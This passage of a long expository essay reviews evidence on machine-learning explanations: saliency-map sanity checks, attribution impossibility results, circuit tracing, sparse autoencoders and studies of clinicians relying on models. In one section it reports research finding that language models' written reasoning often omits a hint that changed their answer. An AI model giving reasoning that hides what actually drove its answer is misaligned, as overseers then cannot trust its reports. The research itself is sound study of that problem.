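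Together with some meteorology, this gives a reason to believe certain forecasts of unprecedented rain. Moist air that meets a cold front produces rain by the same physics in Dubai as in Florida, so a pattern learned in one place should hold in the other. Before the next such storm, a forecaster can check whether the training data include one of the same type and strength anywhere in the world. If they include none, the evidence gives good reason to doubt the forecast. Even if they include one, the forecast may be too low. GraphCast's training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm of rain, but the model forecast only 30 to 60 mm for five later storms that each brought at least 90 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to the tendency of neural networks to smooth out fine detail.

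The same kind of knowledge could have raised doubts about the first sepsis model before any hospital measured its accuracy. Antibiotics are linked to sepsis in the data because doctors prescribe them when they suspect it, not because they cause it, and there was no reason to expect that link to be equally useful everywhere. Knowledge also helps when a model's parameters stand for real quantities. Highfield describes how Coveney's team examined CovidSim, a simulation of the pandemic with 940 parameters, and found that three of them accounted for at least half of the variation in its predicted deaths. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Doctors can estimate that time from patients, but nobody can measure the weight of a connection in a neural network that way.

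Researchers often lack the necessary causal knowledge. Grote and colleagues note that, outside the obvious cases, it can be hard to say whether relying on a statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust. Cosmologists face this problem with σ₈. In the IllustrisTNG simulations, stars and black holes push gas around, which reduces the clustering of matter on small scales by up to 27%. In CROCODILE, the reduction is only a few per cent. Until cosmologists know which simulation is closer to the real universe, they have no causal reason to expect a network trained on either one to estimate the real σ₈ correctly.

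## Do explanations report what the model did?

The meteorologists who studied the Dubai storm found out what GraphCast had relied on by retraining it on altered data. Retraining a model is too much work for a doctor who doubts a single diagnosis. A post-hoc explanation is much quicker to produce, but it is good evidence about the model only if it is faithful, meaning it accurately describes what the model computed.

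People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. A heatmap that highlights a bird's head seems right because a person would have looked there, but the network may have used something else. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare the heatmap with, but they can change the network or its input and see whether the explanation changes accordingly.

### Scrambling the network

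An image classifier can no longer tell a bird from a bus if its trained weights are replaced with random numbers, so a heatmap of what it relied on should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of heatmap this way. They randomised a classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and drew new maps at each step.

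The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Someone who saw the bird outlined would probably conclude that the network had based its prediction on the bird, even if its weights were random. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

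Integrated gradients, another popular method, was harder to judge. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but people could still make out the bird. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies a measure of the network's sensitivity to each pixel by how far that pixel differs from a reference image, which is often black. If the reference is black and the picture shows a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero, so only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, whatever the network computes.

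Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

This kind of test can rule a method out but can't show that it is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that drew random blotches, different for every network, would pass it.

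### Removing the important features

Another test is to remove the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. However, the output may change simply because the altered input is unfamiliar, as when a network trained only on whole photographs is shown one with a grey square over part of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model encountered inputs changed in that way during training. Hiding words is thus a fair test of a language model trained on text with hidden words.

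*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses a version of the test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018. Researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap highlights in each training image, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The heatmaps in the 2020 paper passed because accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were deleted.

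Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar grey squares, but it tests a different model. In the example of the disease with two signs, one network used the blood test, another used blood pressure, and both scored 94%. A faithful explanation of the first network would cite the blood test. If researchers delete the blood test from the data and retrain, the new network will use blood pressure and still score about 94%. That score would suggest that the blood test hadn't mattered, although the original network used nothing else.

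### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

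Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement between six methods. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's list of the 11 most important words in a text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words held the same rank in both lists. Ranking the words of a typical text at random would give about 2%. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, ranked pixels in unrelated orders (0.001).

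Some of the better scores are less reassuring than they look. On data about criminal defendants, the researchers compared each method's top five features, but the data had only seven features in total. Two random lists of five from those seven would share 71% of their entries on average.

They also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

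Two explanations that disagree may both be correct, because their methods may measure different things. In the earlier example of a patient's risk, withholding fact A lowered the prediction by 40 points while SHAP credited A with 30, and both figures were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide credit among features, concludes that they all rely on assumptions. It recommends that anyone who publishes a heatmap or ranking also state the choices behind it, such as the reference input. For example, an applicant's income may count in their favour if the reference is the average applicant, but against them if it is the average successful applicant.

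*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, training models so that their explanations agree more. That would spare users a difficult choice between explanations, but explanations can agree because they share a mistake, as can happen when several teams reconstruct an image of a black hole from the same incomplete data.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers know what a good explanation should show if they have planted the reason for a prediction themselves, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow behind the wolves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this more systematically. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age, and the network learned to rely on the tag. They planted similar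 shortcuts in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using the tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. They did the same for a normal network that didn't rely on the tag, using the same tagged pictures. For the dog photographs, the scores were:

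| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network didn't use it as when it did. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, where scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that used the tag and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the one that didn't. Guided Backpropagation scored highest with the networks that used the tag, even though it had failed the scrambling test. This is probably because it highlights edges, and a printed tag has sharp ones. A method can therefore appear to detect a shortcut when it is responding only to the picture.

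All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Shortcuts that nobody suspects are even harder to detect. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where a heatmap can't highlight it. The heatmaps for these X-rays often differed from those of a normal network, but an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison.

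In a further experiment with 200 people, participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject a faulty network, whichever explanation method they used. Among those who had been warned, only the users of TCAV rejected the network. TCAV estimates how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes, so it can test only for concepts that somebody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

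These results fit the husky experiment better than they might seem to, because the snow was easy to see and many of the students already suspected that the model was using it. Nobody was trying to mislead the students, though people can manipulate explanations deliberately.

### A theorem about sharing credit

Experiments leave open the possibility that a better method would do better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole family of methods has a limit. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

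- **Completeness:** the credits for all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some reference cases.
- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's credit is the same as it would be if that function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that some reference cases lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about, and that the model belongs to a family that includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition.

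Suppose a bank uses three models that look only at income, and the two reference applicants earn £20,000 and £40,000. An applicant earning £30,000 wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The models give these probabilities of approval:

| Model | £20,000 | £29,000 | £30,000 | £31,000 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 62% | 60% | 58% | 20% |
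| C | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The average prediction over the reference applicants is 40% for every model, so completeness gives income a credit of 60 − 40 = 20 points under each. But earning £1,000 more would help the applicant under model A, hurt under model B and make no difference under model C. The credit depends on what the models do at £20,000 and £40,000, which is irrelevant to whether earning £1,000 more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with other inputs.

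The general result concerns any rule for answering a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near a given case, such as "does the output respond to this feature?", from the credits alone:

lowest chance of a correct "yes" + lowest chance of a correct "no" ≤ 1

Each chance is the lowest over all the models in the family for which that answer is right. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing. In particular, a positive credit doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a credit of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer study in which researchers took credits near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients to trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

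This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like A, B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could identify how the networks' outputs responded to moderate changes in one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in nearly every case. On the five tabular datasets, simpler methods such as LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, but those tests concerned single pixels, which a radiologist would seldom ask about.

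The theorem still allows several methods. Credits describe linear models correctly, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. People can also change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and they want to know whether changing some features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Five random changes to one feature would reveal such an effect at least 92% of the time, without false alarms. But if the effect might require a particular combination of ten features, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. That takes little computation for a credit model but may take a lot for a very large one.

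Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, so a faithful ranking will change from model to model. In a simulation with two equally important features, their order flipped about half the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving credit to groups of features instead. This avoids an arbitrary choice between correlated features, but it doesn't show which of them the model used.

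### How much does circuit tracing recover?

Methods that credit a prediction to its inputs leave out what happens between input and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that tries to trace those intermediate steps in language models. Because single units in these models often respond to many unrelated things, the researchers train a replacement for part of the model, built from millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature, for example as "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers then graph which features strengthened which others on the way to the next word.

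Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers predicted the effect of a specific change inside the model and then observed it.

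But the method often recovers much less. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues report more detailed figures for a smaller model with 18 layers:

- On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement chose the same next word half the time.
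- For a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. About 61% of the influence on the output ran entirely through features, without passing through a correction term.
- When they made the same change inside both versions, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over further layers.

Two models can give the same output through different computations, so the match that the correction terms produce is not evidence that the graph is right. The method also takes as given how the model directs its attention from one word to another. When Claude picked the right option in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had identified the correct answer but not how.

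Two other weaknesses matter more for predictions that nobody can test. In a request full of misspellings and random capitals, nearly all the activity fell into the correction terms, so the method may fail on the unusual inputs that people most need explained. Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could run every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, but nobody can run every possible request to check a feature labelled "harmful request".

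*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a circuit-finding method that ranked first on a public benchmark when the paper appeared. The benchmark covers four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tests how well a model's output is preserved when researchers disrupt everything outside the proposed circuit. A high score shows that researchers have found the parts that matter for a task, but they still have to work out what those parts compute.

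### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If the items match concepts the model uses, the active ones show what the model is representing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activity. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce much of a network's activity without finding the features that make it up.

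They also repeated the scrambling idea on real networks, comparing trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close scores show that these tests can't be used to determine whether an autoencoder has found real features, so older studies that relied on such tests are weaker evidence than they seemed. The trained autoencoders may still have learned something.

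Probes are much simpler than autoencoders and often detect a known concept at least as well. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise the concept in a network's activity. On artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), simple probes scored 0.974 out of 1, while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces an autoencoder that clearly beat earlier ones on one benchmark, but only marginally on a broader collection of 113 datasets. It notes that Kantamneni and colleagues found little advantage from autoencoders on that collection in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that part of the apparent advantage in that study shrank when the researchers compared autoencoders with a stronger probe. It also warns that studies with better and worse results differ in too many ways to attribute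 the difference to a single cause.

Probes need labelled examples, so people can use them only for concepts they already have in mind. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, such as the hospital tag. They might still do that even if they perform worse than probes. Missing more than 90% of the true features is a more serious problem, because the tag could easily be among those missed.

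### Does written reasoning mention what mattered?

Researchers test a language model's written reasoning by asking it the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, a faithful account should normally mention it. In early 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Written reasoning can therefore leave out a deciding factor, but developers have since replaced both models several times, so these rates may not hold for today's models.

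A model can also make the opposite mistake and cite something that had no effect. If 20 of 100 pieces of information influence a model's answers, a model that cites nothing is still right about the other 80. To avoid rewarding this, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) averages the share of influential pieces that the model cites and the share of uninfluential pieces that it leaves out. A model that cites nothing then scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, as does one that cites everything or guesses. The paper reports that a form of training based on counterfactual comparisons makes models better at naming what influenced them.

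These tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. A historian who asks a model about an event with no surviving witnesses can delete one of the documents they gave it and see whether its answer changes. This shows whether the model relied on the document, though not whether it was right to do so.

Deleting documents can't test the reasoning steps a model writes for itself. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing the circuits behind individual sentences and comparing them with the text. This is a sensible way to look for a mismatch, but circuit tracing still leaves much of a model's computation unexplained.

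### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept much of this evidence. Oh acknowledges the impossibility theorem and the study of planted shortcuts, but still defends explanations as a source of ideas to test. Grote and colleagues see explanation methods as one part of a trial-and-error process that also includes subject knowledge, outside data and retraining. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves think the goals of interpretability are achievable if people specify exactly what question they want answered and choose a method that can answer that question.

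These replies are convincing when the aim is to find faults. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag or the snow behind a wolf, an engineer can remove it from the image and run the network again. If the output changes, it no longer matters whether the heatmap was faithful. Even a method with many false alarms can be worth using if each alarm is quick to check.

An explanation that looks sensible gives the engineer no suspect feature to cover up and test. It is reassuring only if the method would probably have revealed any fault. The earlier calculation used 300 sensible explanations to limit a hospital's badly founded predictions to about 1%, but it assumed that the explanations would reveal every bad reason. If they reveal only one in ten, the limit rises to about 10%. The hospital can estimate how often explanations reveal reliance on hospital tags by planting some, but it can't plant shortcuts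 that nobody has thought of, so it can't state a limit for those.

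## Do explanations help people rely on the right predictions?

Even when an explanation reveals a fault, a doctor who sees it may still accept the prediction. Researchers have therefore watched professionals use opaque models at work and have run experiments to see whether explanations improve their decisions.

### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of fieldwork with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Each department used a different neural network. One marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Published studies had reported good results for all three networks, but none of the networks came with explanations. The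 radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the network's output, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched.

The radiologists then wanted to know why. A lung specialist asked how the network could tell which spots were nodules, and the bone specialists wondered which bones it was using. Nobody could tell them, and only the lung specialists regularly took the network's results into account. These specialists zoomed in on each mark, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. One doctor who had missed three marked spots accepted two of them and rejected the third. Another rejected two marks after seeing that they were normal bone.

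The marks showed the lung specialists where to look when they examined the patient again, but none of this told them how the network worked. They thought the extra time was worthwhile because the network occasionally found a real nodule that they had overlooked. This informal track record leaves out the nodules that both the doctor and the network missed. One senior radiologist felt very comfortable reporting a clear lung when neither had found anything, but that agreement is only reassuring if the doctor and the network tend to miss different nodules.

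The breast specialists read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes each, and mostly dismissed the network's marks on areas they had already judged harmless. They also wouldn't cancel a biopsy when the network had marked nothing. The bone specialists got answers such as "11 years 8 months", but their textbook of standard X-rays went up in whole years. They could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked full information about what happened to the breast patients, so they couldn't say whether ignoring the network led to worse treatment.

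A leader of AI research at the hospital took the reliabilist view that users don't need explanations if they can see that a tool performs well, but the radiologists didn't behave that way. Perhaps they should have deferred to the tool more, but as Funer (2022) points out in *The Deception of Certainty*, physicians may also have to justify a recommendation to the patient or to third parties.

### Why more acceptance isn't better reliance

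Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A doctor either accepts each answer or gives the opposite one. These invented counts show what might happen with different kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Final answers right |
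|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| Persuasive | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Easy to check | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 72 + 16 = 88 |

The persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 72 to 90, but the doctor ends up with fewer right answers. An experiment that used only the 80 correct answers would not show this, and the persuasive explanations would score as well as the checkable ones. Participants in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* saw only correct advice, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

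Final accuracy can also be misleading. A doctor who accepted all 100 answers would get 80 right, more than the doctor without explanations, but would catch none of the 20 mistakes.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance for numerical predictions as relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own, and not when it is worse. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. When they also saw explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier scans, the error fell to 14.3 days and appropriate reliance went from 65.8% to 69.2%. Both changes could be due to chance, although the clinicians' confidence rose slightly.

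Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and they hadn't been trained to estimate age by eye.

### Puzzles and arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one experiment, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the model's answer and 48.8% after the explanation.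 Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

In a second experiment, 100 people did puzzles chosen so that the model was right on 60% of them. Heatmaps, written explanations and displays of the model's probabilities did not help significantly more than the model's answer alone. People who read the written explanations corrected only 16% of the model's mistakes.

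Cohen and colleagues then switched to logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. This time the model's written explanations helped a great deal:

| What people saw with the model's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
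| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy figures can be calculated from the other two columns. For people who saw the model's explanation, for example, accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. Only this group beat the model alone, because they accepted more correct answers and caught more mistakes. They still failed to correct over half of the mistakes.

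The results probably differ because anyone can compare a written argument with the question line by line, while checking a verbal description of a visual pattern may take as much work as solving the puzzle. But the difference could also be due to the newer model that wrote the LSAT explanations, or to chance, since each group had only 20 people.

### The cost of checking

People who accept too much may just be economising on effort. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on how people and AI can supervise other AI systems, says that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. In a simple version of the trade-off, checking is worth the trouble if

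time to check < chance the model is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × time the mistake would cost.

Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake wastes 100 minutes, and a check always reveals it. Checking then saves an average of 10 minutes per prediction, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the only way to check is to redo the task, which takes 20 minutes, a busy person will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 5 minutes makes checking worthwhile. But if checking the explanation would reveal only one mistake in ten, it would save an average of 1 minute, which doesn't justify spending 5.

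*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people become more likely to defer to an output as it gets harder to verify, which fits the LSAT result. People may therefore defer most to predictions that nobody can test, where mistakes are hardest to discover.

Some medical evidence also favours explanations that doctors can check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without help or with advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step explanation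 connected these facts, which a radiologist could check against the case notes, to a correct diagnosis of cancer that had started in the eye.

Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and 75% when it gave the short answer, and that 5-point difference could account for much of the 7.2-point gain. The advantage over the short answer also stopped being statistically significant once Spitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between the radiologists. Another format, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, helped little. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, the list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

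Examples can be easier to use than heatmaps. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts made predictions with a model's help, using tables and text. Showing them similar cases improved their performance, but highlighting important features didn't. If people know how the similar cases turned out, they get some evidence about the answer as well as the model. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) also found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they had explanations.

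### Clinicians and a biased model

A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right. People given explanations sometimes deferred to the model instead of evaluating its suggestions.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a model with a known bias. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The other results were:

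| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they clearly didn't recover the full loss.

The explanations should have made the bias visible. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and whose heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The students in the husky experiment could easily see that snow was a bad reason. It is much harder for a clinician looking at a highlighted patch of bone to infer that the model is using it to guess the patient's age.

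Heatmaps don't seem to help specialists much either. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant.

### Learning when the model is wrong

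Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that experiments were giving people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the 74 papers in a large meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together, but it did matter which of them was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds, a model was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. For detecting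 fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the model and 69% together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

Berger and colleagues split the results by whether participants got feedback, and compared the person and model together with whichever did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range around that figure includes zero. Only 24 results had both, and no experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern.

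If the pattern is real, a plausible reason is that people who see the answers can learn which explanations are warning signs. They can discover, for instance, that the model tends to be wrong when its explanation cites the background of a photograph. Without answers, they have to guess. People who use a model for predictions that nobody can check could practise on similar cases with known answers, but they would have to assume that the same warning signs apply to the predictions they can't check.

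### Confidence and track records

A hospital could instead tell doctors how often the model is right, or how confident it is about each patient. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged scores from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

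That result is useful because training alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points among physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. But the researchers in the 2026 trial inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may detect those more easily than errors they would also make. Physicians in that trial also saw the benchmark score and the ratings together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

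Elsewhere, confidence displays have helped less. Probabilities didn't help people with the LSAT questions. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that they would have been right 69.5% of the time under a simple rule that takes the model's answer when its first choice is far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise keeps the person's. The rule was applied to answers already collected, so it still needs testing on new people, but the result suggests that people didn't fully use the useful information in the probabilities.

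A few correct predictions can lead people to trust a system more than those predictions justify, and so to accept its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

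People can also rely on a model too little. Stanford HAI's *AI Can Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a 2024 trial in which ChatGPT-4 alone had a median score of about 92 on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76 with its help and 74 without. A good track record is a reason for doctors to defer to a model more, as long as the new patients resemble those the record is based on.

When nobody can test a prediction, the confidence figure displayed with it may be wrong, as the cosmology network's uncertainty estimates were. A user who trusted that figure would be overconfident through no fault of their own.

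### When an explanation feels right

A convincing explanation supports a prediction only if people are convinced more often by explanations of correct predictions than by explanations of wrong ones. In the invented table, the doctor with persuasive explanations accepted 90 answers, of which 72 were right. That is 80%, the same as the model's accuracy on all 100 questions, so the answers that convinced the doctor were no more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. The doctor with checkable explanations accepted 76 answers, of which 72, or about 95%, were right.

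The two doctors might feel equally sure. In the experiments with visual puzzles and ultrasound images, explanations raised confidence without a significant gain in accuracy, so people can't safely treat the feeling of understanding as evidence that a prediction is right. A hospital can measure how often that feeling accompanies a correct prediction by recording which explanations convince its doctors on cases with known diagnoses. It can't do this for predictions whose correct answers it never learns, so doctors need something else to check in those cases. A lung specialist can zoom in on a marked spot and see a nodule, which is a useful check because the spot would usually look different if the network were wrong.

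## Can a result be known if nobody understands it?

Knowing that something is true differs from understanding why, and people need the two for different purposes. A lung specialist who sees a nodule knows it is there but may have no idea why it grew. A sailor with a tide table knows that high water in an estuary is at 6:40 without knowing anything about the Moon. An engineer planning a barrier across that estuary has to understand tides, because the barrier will change them and the table describes only the estuary as it is now.

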